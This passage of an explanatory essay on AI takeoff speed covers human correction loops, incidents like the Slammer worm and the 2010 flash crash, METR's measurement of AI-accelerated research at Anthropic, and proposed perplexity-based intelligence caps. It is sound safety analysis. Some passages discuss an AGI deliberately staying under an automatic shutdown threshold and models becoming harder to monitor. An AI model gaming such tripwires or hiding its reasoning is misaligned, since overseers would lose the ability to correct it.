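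Several commenters on the post about terms would give up the pairs of opposites. One observes that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, while others require more than ten years. Another suggests speaking of days-long, months-long, years-long and decades-long takeoffs. This would be clearer, provided that people also said when they think a takeoff begins and ends. In a years-long takeoff, engineers who test a new version every two months could do a lot, but a parliament might not have time to pass its first law on AI.

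## How fast people can notice, decide and correct

Bugaj and Goertzel fear a hard takeoff because it would leave people and the AGI no chance to refine their relations step by step. How fast the AGI rises matters here only relative to how fast people respond. A one-year takeoff would give people who thought ten times as fast as we do the equivalent of ten years, and people who thought ten times as slowly about five weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another paper from Forethought, describes a similar thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 brings all the same new technology, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

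### The correction loop

To control a machine by correcting it, people have to go round a loop. They notice a fault, decide what to do about it, change the machine, and check whether the change worked. They can't skip the check, because a correction may teach the machine something narrower than they intended. A simple ratio gives a rough idea of how many chances they get:

possible corrections = length of the ascent ÷ time for one loop

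Nobody knows how long these loops would take for an AGI, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose an operator watching the machine needs ten minutes per loop, a development team needs a month, and a legislature needs three years. The table shows how many loops each could complete.

| Who corrects | One loop | Ascent of one day | Ascent of six months | Ascent of five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
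| Operator | 10 minutes | 144 | about 26,000 | about 263,000 |
| Development team | 1 month | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Legislature | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The six-month takeoff is soft for the team but hard for the legislature, which would still be holding hearings when the takeoff ended. In a five-year takeoff, the legislature could pass one law and see how it worked, but would not have time to amend it.

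The operator's large numbers are misleading, because in ten minutes a person can do little to an AGI except pause it or cut off its network connection. Changing what it values is a job for the team. But a pause can give the team time. If the operator stops a one-day ascent at noon and keeps the machine off for three months, the team gets three loops it would not otherwise have had.

The ratio also overstates the team's ability to keep up if the rise accelerates. Suppose the AGI's ability doubles in the first three months of a six-month ascent, again in the next six weeks, then in three weeks, and so on. The team still gets six loops, but the AGI has completed only two doublings when the fifth loop ends, and all the later ones come during the sixth. In such a case, a more useful measure is how much the machine changes during one loop. If it changes a great deal, the team's correction will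 be designed for a much earlier version of the machine.

### Machines that have already outrun people

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention two cases in which computer systems that were not close to AGI did harm before anyone could react: a worm in 2003 and a stock-market crash in 2010.

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread early on Saturday 25 January 2003. The program, only 376 bytes long, sent copies of itself to random internet addresses and infected any computer there that ran a vulnerable version of Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still infected more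 than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all. It had no instructions to destroy anything, but the congestion made cash machines fail and airlines cancel flights.

Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites had begun to block the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that little else needed. This relieved the networks but did not limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They added that if the worm had stopped sending copies once it had spread, and lain dormant, people might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

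An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes and took fourteen hours to infect some 359,000 computers. If operators needed an hour to notice, decide and correct, they had time for fourteen corrections against Code Red and none against Slammer. Yet Code Red infected far more computers, so the extra time evidently did not save most of its victims. Slammer's victims had also had about six months before the attack to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and they had not done so.

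An automatic brake did some good in the crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment firm hedging its holdings set a program to sell 75,000 contracts on the future value of the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, while prices fell rapidly. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, reports in *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) that the Dow Jones index was soon down 1,010 points on the day, about 9%.

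At 2:45:28, software at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, more buyers came forward, and prices steadied when trading resumed, according to the regulators' final report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but its account of the timing matches the regulators'.

The pause covered only one market. In others, shares in the consulting firm Accenture kept falling, and more than two minutes later some sold for one cent. The selling program also continued until 2:51, when prices were already rising, the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A separate rule would have halted trading across the whole stock market if the Dow had fallen 10%, but it never fell quite that far.

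Slammer never improved itself, and the selling program had one routine task, so a machine clearly doesn't have to be intelligent to act faster than people can correct it. The defence that worked in 2010 was automatic. People had decided in advance what a computer should do if prices fell too fast, so nobody at the exchange had to understand why they were falling.

A laboratory could do something similar with an AGI, such as having its computers shut down automatically if the AGI's processor use doubled within an hour. But someone has to choose the threshold before knowing what the danger will look like. An AGI that knew about a limit could also stay under it on purpose, as the Dow stayed under the 10% limit by accident. A market crash is also easier to undo. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from the market, but nobody could count on reversing a superintelligence's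 actions.

### Would anyone notice?

Engineers and automatic shutdown rules both need some sign that the AGI has begun to rise. In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel tended to agree with people who thought the signs would be plain. He mentioned orders for hardware, odd network traffic and new patterns in how the machine used its memory. One of his readers argued that an AI that turns against its makers at the start of its rise is not yet superintelligent, and must first go through many rounds of self-improvement that people could see from outside. A superintelligence might be able to fool an automatic circuit breaker, the reader added, but the AI would have to get past the breaker before it became superintelligent.

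The reader who disagreed and pointed out that AI researchers go home to sleep also doubted that the signs would be much use. Memory use appears on a screen as a wavy line, and a new wiggle may only mean that the software is clearing out old data. Network activity may be the operating system updating itself, and in many laboratories the light that shows it is dusty and faces a wall. The reader granted that someone who pulled the plug at anything unusual might be safer, but said they wouldn't get much done.

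Better monitoring would deal with the fluff but not the false alarms. Imagine a company that runs 1,000 copies of its AI under an automatic monitor, which raises about one false alarm for every 1,000 hours a copy runs. The engineers get about one false alarm an hour, day and night. Before long they will make the monitor less sensitive or wait for several alarms before acting, and either change will make them slower to notice a real problem.

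Goertzel's argument works better for hardware than for software. An AGI that buys ten thousand processors needs a seller, a building and a lot of electricity, so several people outside the laboratory would know about it. But it might find a better way to use the processors it already has without leaving any sign that a person could interpret. Recent evidence doesn't support optimism either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

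The same reader's remark that the people in charge might not want to stop the AGI concerns deciding rather than noticing. A team that expects its AGI to make it rich may watch the rise closely and let it continue. In Goertzel's story about Azerbaijan, the whole world can see what is happening, and nobody acts. More monitoring would not help in such cases. Someone would need both the authority to stop the AGI and a reason to do so.

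### Could people react faster?

Besides slowing the machine, people could try to notice, decide and correct faster themselves. Vinge recommended intelligence amplification for this reason. He also hoped that the internet would allow very large numbers of thoughtful people to follow events and offer advice. That would probably help people notice faults, since one of a million users may spot something that ten engineers miss, but it might not speed up decisions, because large groups seldom agree faster than small ones.

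The physicist David Deutsch was more confident. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he suggested our ability to deal with change will increase along with the speed of technology. If he is right, a faster ascent need not be harder to correct. If the ascent takes a tenth as long, but so does noticing a problem, deciding what to do and correcting it, people can still make the same number of corrections. Deutsch also denied that AGIs could ever be superintelligent. He thinks human minds can already reason about anything, so computers can at best speed up the experiments that test our theories. On this view, people might fall behind a machine but could always catch up with its reasoning later.

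*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that not everything would speed up together, because people's thinking, learning and conversation are hard to accelerate and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. The paper imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

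So the time for one loop isn't fixed, because people can nearly always decide faster if they are willing to decide worse. The ratio doesn't distinguish hasty corrections from careful ones. AI advisers could reduce the loss of quality from deciding faster, for example by setting out a president's options in seconds. The paper predicts that such advisers would help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. If people also let AI make the decisions, the loop could run at machine speed, but its success would then depend on the AI's values.

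A direct way to speed up people's responses would be to enhance their brains. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as too fast even for enhanced people, but they think enhancement could help in a soft one. They suggest it might help most when the AI's rise depends on better hardware, because enhanced people could control the equipment needed to make that hardware. They also warn that enhancement technology may arrive after the AI, and that enhanced people might build something dangerous.

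Sotala and Yampolskiy are fairly hopeful that human enhancement could gain time, but they report several reasons to doubt that the benefit would last. Kurzweil thought that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades. Moravec expected uploaded minds to lose out to AGIs unless they changed into something very unlike a human. Uploading could also come too late. Yudkowsky compared it to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, which is much harder than working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747.

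If uploading came first, a team of uploaded researchers could think much faster than ordinary people and so have far more time to work on safety. They would also have tremendous power, so everyone else would have to be able to trust them.

How much a team gains from thinking faster depends on how it spends the time between corrections. In the month-long loop in the table, the team spends perhaps ten days on thinking and discussion and the other twenty on retraining the AGI and testing it. If the researchers think a hundred times as fast, the ten days shrink to less than two and a half hours, but the loop still takes twenty days. They can then make nine corrections during a six-month ascent instead of six. To make many more, the team would need to speed up the training and testing too. That might require faster computers, which the AGI could also use.

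### How long institutions take

The European Union's AI Act is a recent example of how long a legislature can take. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2026, more than five years and three months later. The Commission can now inspect the models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month. An AGI that began a five-year ascent on the day of the proposal would have finished about three months before these powers began.

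That comparison is a little unfair to the legislators. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the legislators added those rules later. The response took about three years and eight months if counted from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out and made such models famous. Nobody was treating the matter as an emergency, and part of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply. But the start of enforcement completes only three steps of the loop. The Commission still has to find out whether the rules work.

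Institutions that already have staff and legal powers can move faster. Two American regulators investigated the crash of 2010 together. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, their staff released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and full findings after almost five months. Recommendations for change took more than nine months. In a six-month ascent, regulators working at this pace would learn by the end what had gone wrong near the start, but would not yet have agreed on a remedy.

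Agreements between countries can take longer still. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Goertzel and Pitt's worry about an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to politicians and the public, as the Soviet satellite did for space travel in 1957. Politicians might not be willing to regulate AGI before then, but human-level AGI could follow soon afterwards, while a new kind of arms-control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate.

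Under Grant Wilson's proposal, which Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe, countries would negotiate before the alarm. They would sign a treaty setting up a body of experts to judge whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other dangerous line of research. Once the experts agreed that there was, every signatory would have to regulate the research or even ban it temporarily. As with the exchange's five-second pause, people would do the slow work of agreeing on a response before they needed it. The experts would still need time to reach a judgment and each government to act on it, so such a treaty might be quick enough for an ascent of five years, but probably not for one of six months.

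## Does AI progress speed itself up?

Whether people have five years or six months to adapt depends largely on whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Writers on takeoff argued about this for decades with almost no direct evidence until 2026, when some came from inside a company that builds AI models.

### Hanson's case for many small steps

In the 1998 email debate with Finney and colleagues, Hanson said that AI research so far suggested that "lots of little insights" were important, and that these take years of reading and experience to accumulate. If so, no single discovery would let one machine get far ahead of everyone else. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if the job took a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson answered that he would first need to hear why the rate would rise so much.

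Hanson also looked for a link between economic growth and the speed of the processors that do the thinking, whether brains or computers. Growth sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, though human brains ran no faster. Then computers became vastly faster, and growth hardly changed. Hal Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to affect growth, and that within a few decades they would do most of it. Hanson replied that even if growth then kept pace with computing power, the economy would double about every two years. That is 41% growth a year, far faster than any in history, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for the scenario Vinge had in mind.

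Damien Sullivan added that computers had long helped improve computers. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that anyone could design a modern chip in two years without that help. He reasoned that the familiar growth of computing power therefore already included this feedback loop. He could see why that growth was exponential but not why it should become explosive.

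Hanson broadened the argument in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the question. He looked at the few times in history when growth had sped up sharply, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, and thought that machine intelligence might bring another such jump. But he expected the gains to spread, because rivals copy, buy and improve on one another's inventions. He also thought that an intelligent machine's ability would come mainly from a huge stock of knowledge, and much less from clever design. If so, a machine couldn't get everything it needed by rewriting its own code. He sympathised with Lenat, who after EURISKO had spent decades filling a program called Cyc with everyday facts.

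Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was wrong to extrapolate from the human record of progress. He wrote in 1998 that this record no longer applies once technology can improve the minds that produce technology, and that positive feedback tends to push things to "unreasonable" extremes. His 2008 argument rested on the same idea, that a self-improving AI changes the researcher as well as the research.

Hanson's figures are evidence against the idea that more thinking automatically brings proportionally faster progress. As he pointed out, nobody would expect the doubling time of computer hardware to halve if twice as many people worked on it next year. But his figures cover only the effect of adding more people of the same kind. No laboratory had ever been able to redesign its researchers' minds, so history could neither confirm nor refute Yudkowsky's claim.

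Yudkowsky's own forecast shows how little evidence anyone had. In 1998 he wrote that, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. A team that needs a month for each correction could make twelve in a year but none in an hour.

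### The proposed bottlenecks

Sandberg, who had argued for the "swell" in 1998, was still asking in 2011 what would hold a self-improving machine back. He listed seven candidates: economic growth, investment, the time that experiments take, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that none of them would prevent an explosion.

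Loosemore and Goertzel say the intelligence explosion would begin when an AGI that can understand its own design starts working on AGI research. An AGI that could only do housework would not start one, because progress would still depend on how fast people think. They consider the explosion up to the point where a machine is between 100 and 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. If a 1,000-fold gain were entirely in speed, a machine could go from high-school physics to discovering relativity in a day.

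They deal with most of the list quickly. Money would not be scarce, since governments that saw a working AGI would compete as they did in the space race. If the software proved too complicated to improve, the AGI could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. Bandwidth and the speed of light would matter little at first because signals in the brain are so slow. A machine that copied the brain's general design would need to pass information along only about once a millisecond, and electronics are far faster than that.

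Hardware might slow this process at first. With a massive effort, people could perhaps build hundreds of world-class supercomputers in a couple of years, but probably not a million. If each copy of the first AGI needed its own supercomputer, there would be few copies to do research until costs came down.

Experiments are the most serious item on the list, since thinking harder doesn't make a silicon crystal grow faster. But Loosemore and Goertzel observe that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good researchers, not about nature being too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent supply and of experimental speed at the same time. They conclude that the limit on experiments must lie further ahead, and that cleverer researchers would find quicker experiments.

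This shows that more intelligence would help, but not that it would make research a thousand times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which researchers spend nine thinking and one waiting for experiments. Its managers will complain about the shortage of researchers. If AGIs did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take a month, all of it spent waiting for experiments, so it would be only ten times as fast. To make it a thousand times as fast, the AGIs would also have to make the experiments a hundred times as fast. Perhaps they could, but the complaints of today's managers don't show that.

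Loosemore and Goertzel allow that the explosion could be slow. They would still call it an explosion of sorts if the climb to 1,000 times human intelligence took a century, because the world would be very different from then on. They also compare an AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. If every doubling took as long as the first, the rise would take fifty years in one case and twenty months in the other. They consider the difference in the underlying process fairly minor, perhaps only that one AGI needs unusual and expensive hardware and has cautious owners.

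An intelligence explosion can therefore be a soft takeoff. In the fifty-year case, people could raise children who then took over teaching the machine. Showing that AI speeds up its own improvement only partly answers whether a takeoff would be soft or hard, because the speed of each cycle also matters.

### How a soft takeoff turns hard

Sotala and Yampolskiy suspect that soft and hard takeoff are "a false dichotomy", since a soft takeoff may turn hard. This could happen without any breakthrough, as machines take over more of the research.

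Suppose people do a share *h* of the work of improving an AI, measured by the time it took when they did everything, and machines do the rest. If the machines' part takes no time, then

speed of progress = 1 ÷ *h*

The part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole job, a relationship computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

Sotala and Yampolskiy write that going from 50% to 1% human involvement could make development "ninety-nine times faster". By the formula, development goes from 2 to 100 times the all-human speed, so it becomes fifty times as fast. Their figure is right only when compared with the all-human speed, since 100 times as fast is, strictly speaking, 99 times faster. The mistake makes the last jump look about twice as large as it is. Their warning still holds, because a laboratory used to a doubling would be no better prepared for a fiftyfold increase than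 for a ninety-ninefold one.

A bigger problem is the assumption that machines take no time. In the last column of the table, they instead work ten times as fast as people.

| Share of the work still done by people | Speed if machines take no time | Speed if machines are ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.2 |

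The two columns are nearly the same until people do less than half the work, so a laboratory at the 50% stage could not tell from its own speed which column it was in. With machines ten times as fast as people, the last jump is only fivefold. Experiments that nobody can shorten would limit progress in the same way. If they took up a tenth of the original time, progress could never be more than ten times as fast, even with no people involved.

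Automating research at a steady pace speeds it up slowly at first and then very quickly. If a laboratory hands over a tenth of its original work each year to machines that do it instantly, it will work twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. It will reach a hundred times its original speed about five weeks before the last of the human work is automated. Someone judging the danger from the first five years would therefore see no cause for alarm.

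This can already be tried on figures from real laboratories. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reported that its output of code had risen eightfold. Thomas Kwa asked how much faster this made the research in a July note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

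A commenter on Kwa's note considered the strictest case, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build and interpreting the results. If that other work used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double the output of code, because the other work would then fill all their time. An eightfold rise exceeds that limit. In Kwa's model, either coding has become at least 23 times as fast and most of the extra code is worth little, or coding has sped up less and the extra code is worth more. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis, but it shows why the number of lines of code is a poor measure of the speed of research.

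### What METR measured at Anthropic

A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on this. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

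METR measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

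The answer depends partly on how the analysts fit the trend line. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR saw two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check.

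AI progress can speed up because AI helps with the research, but also because a company hires more people or buys more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed.

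The public can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts made them harder to verify.

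Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict the doubling. If people were twelve times as fast at tasks that used to fill 55% of their time, and no faster at the rest, they would work about twice as fast overall. Sotala and Yampolskiy's formula also gives a twofold speed-up when people still do half the work, a stage they had warned might look safe.

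Even within Anthropic, it was not obvious whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. The company had set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the mid-July models already had.

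Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, one doubling does not show that the process will run away. METR found that progress had sped up and that AI was probably responsible, but it did not measure whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. A good coding assistant could double the pace once without causing any further acceleration.

### Whether AI can choose the experiments

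For the pace to keep rising, AI would have to take over deciding which experiments to run, as well as coding. This matters for the argument about bottlenecks because a laboratory that has to wait for its computers can make more progress with the same machines if it wastes fewer experiments. For example, if only one experiment in ten gave a useful result, an AI that chose experiments well enough to raise that to two in ten would double the number of useful results without any extra chips.

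Two tests suggest that the models' research judgment still falls short. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which researchers gave agents the main questions of unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data and then stuck to unpromising ones. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for AI models. The evidence is limited to two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work.

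In Anthropic's TASTE test, a model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one in each pair. Human researchers agree with the test's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model the company tried, agreed 60% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the human rate. People's share of the research work may be shrinking, but it still includes deciding which research to pursue.

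### Forecasts built on the measurements

METR's figure covers one year at one company, so a forecast also has to assume how the pace will change. Small differences in that assumption have large effects. For example, the measurements so far fit both a pace that stays at twice the old one and a pace that starts there and then doubles every year. If superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, it arrives in five years under the first assumption and in a little over two under the second.

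The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a sharper speed-up. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress considerably. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said it now seemed that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The group's forecast rested mainly on the estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, so it should not count as separate evidence from METR's.

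The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that fully automating coding would take three to five years longer than the group's previous model had implied. An update the following summer made only slight changes. The group is right to revise its forecasts when the evidence changes, but forecasts that shift by years within twelve months are not a firm basis for planning.

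Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018. According to Mother Jones, he now sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. His tone has changed, but this doesn't contradict his earlier view, because the slow takeoff he described was still fast by ordinary standards and ended in explosive growth.

Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the odds that AI research is fully automated in 2027 at somewhat below even, and worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He finds that real jobs are messier than tests, and that models can handle only much shorter jobs than the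 forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. This measurement covers work that METR's index largely leaves out.

### Experiments that take as long as they take

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a computer simulation to revisit the problem of slow experiments. An artificial researcher faces a pool of hypotheses and gains new abilities by finding the useful ones, some of which lead to others. Its intelligence is the probability β that it picks the best available hypothesis rather than one at random. Each test takes a fixed time, however intelligent the researcher is.

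If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)*r*

An ordinary researcher in the simulation has β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has β = 0.9. When one hypothesis in ten is useful, the ordinary researcher succeeds 19% of the time and the superintelligent one 91%, so the superintelligence finds useful hypotheses 4.8 times as fast. When useful hypotheses are extremely rare, random choice almost never works, and the advantage approaches its maximum of nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however hard the problem is.

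Luuk ran each of six scenarios a hundred times at every level of intelligence. The superintelligence finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary researcher. Its advantage was largest where useless hypotheses were common, mainly because they slowed the ordinary researcher down. In one pair of scenarios, adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised the advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, while the superintelligence's time rose only from 12 steps to 13.

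Test speed mattered more than intelligence. Physical experiments might take a hundred times as long as digital ones, and at that speed even a researcher that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Compulsory approvals also slowed the superintelligence proportionally more, because it had little wasted effort to cut. In the digital scenario, they reduced its advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

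Much of this follows from how Luuk set up the simulation. Loosemore and Goertzel expected a superintelligence to design quicker experiments, but the simulated researcher can't. It also never becomes more intelligent, because β stays fixed throughout each run. The simulation therefore doesn't test recursive self-improvement. The ninefold limit is the ratio of the two values that Luuk chose. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, as in mathematics.

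The simulation still helps show where experiments would slow a takeoff and where they wouldn't. Luuk's argument concerns a superintelligence that needs new physical technology, such as nanotechnology, to dominate the world. Experiments would limit how fast such an AGI gains power, which is how Sotala and Yampolskiy define a takeoff. Bugaj and Goertzel define it by intelligence. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, and Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital fields. An AI might therefore become far more intelligent than people within months, then have to wait years for physical experiments. By Bugaj and Goertzel's 2007 definition, this could be a hard takeoff even though the outside world had hardly changed.

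### What this means for the three scenarios

By Bugaj and Goertzel's test, the acceleration so far is soft. People still direct the research at Anthropic, mostly using AI as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Suppose again that a team needs a month for each correction. If progress doubles in speed, the models advance in that month as far as they used to in two. This is uncomfortable, but the team can still recognise the model it set out to correct. If progress became a hundred times faster, the models would advance during each correction as far as they used to in more than eight years, and the kind of teaching Bugaj and Goertzel describe would no longer be possible.

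The evidence also makes the fastest versions of hard takeoff less likely, at least with present methods. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. A new model every month or two is quick, but far slower than the milliseconds at the short end of the guesses that Bugaj and Goertzel reported. A takeoff over several months, at the long end of those guesses, remains possible. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

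At a 2024 conference on AGI in Panama, Goertzel said that a human-level AGI could become radically superhuman within a few years, unless it held back its own development out of caution. That is close to the semihard takeoff he had described ten years earlier. The measurements of 2026 are compatible with it, but they are equally compatible with a soft takeoff that is about to turn hard, since both would look much the same while people still do half the work. Capped intelligence also remains possible, because METR measured a company that was trying to improve its models, so its result isn't evidence of what would happen if people tried to stop them at a limit.

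## Could a limit on machine intelligence be set and kept?

In 2007, a cap was a limit that one team might build into one machine, but in November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed limits for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other tests, but they gave no figure for any limit and named nobody to enforce it.

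### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about what comes next in a text. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token that might follow. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed. If those were p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

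Suppose the next three words of a text are "the cat sat", and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect score is 1, but no model can reach it on ordinary text. If the next word reports the result of a fair coin toss, for example, even a superintelligence can do no better than give each result a probability of 1/2.

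Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before Altman and Brockman's essay. On a test made from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be.

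He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning might make this possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set the limit or a date.

Perplexity stays useful as models improve, unlike ordinary tests, which become too easy. Researchers could hardly compare GPT-2 with a current model on today's mathematics problems, but they can compare how well each predicts text. Pachocki adds that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI does, so it could still track a takeoff after people had stopped doing most of the research.

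Companies can't yet compare their scores directly because they test on different texts and divide them into tokens differently, but this looks fixable. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft ran one of its models on OpenAI's test with the same tokens and reported a score of 0.819. Companies that use different tokens could measure the loss per byte of text instead.

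Interpreting a score is harder. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, but it gives no score for a person. As Yudkowsky remarked when he saw the figures, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore enforce a limit of 0.72 perfectly without knowing which abilities it had allowed.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and released Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

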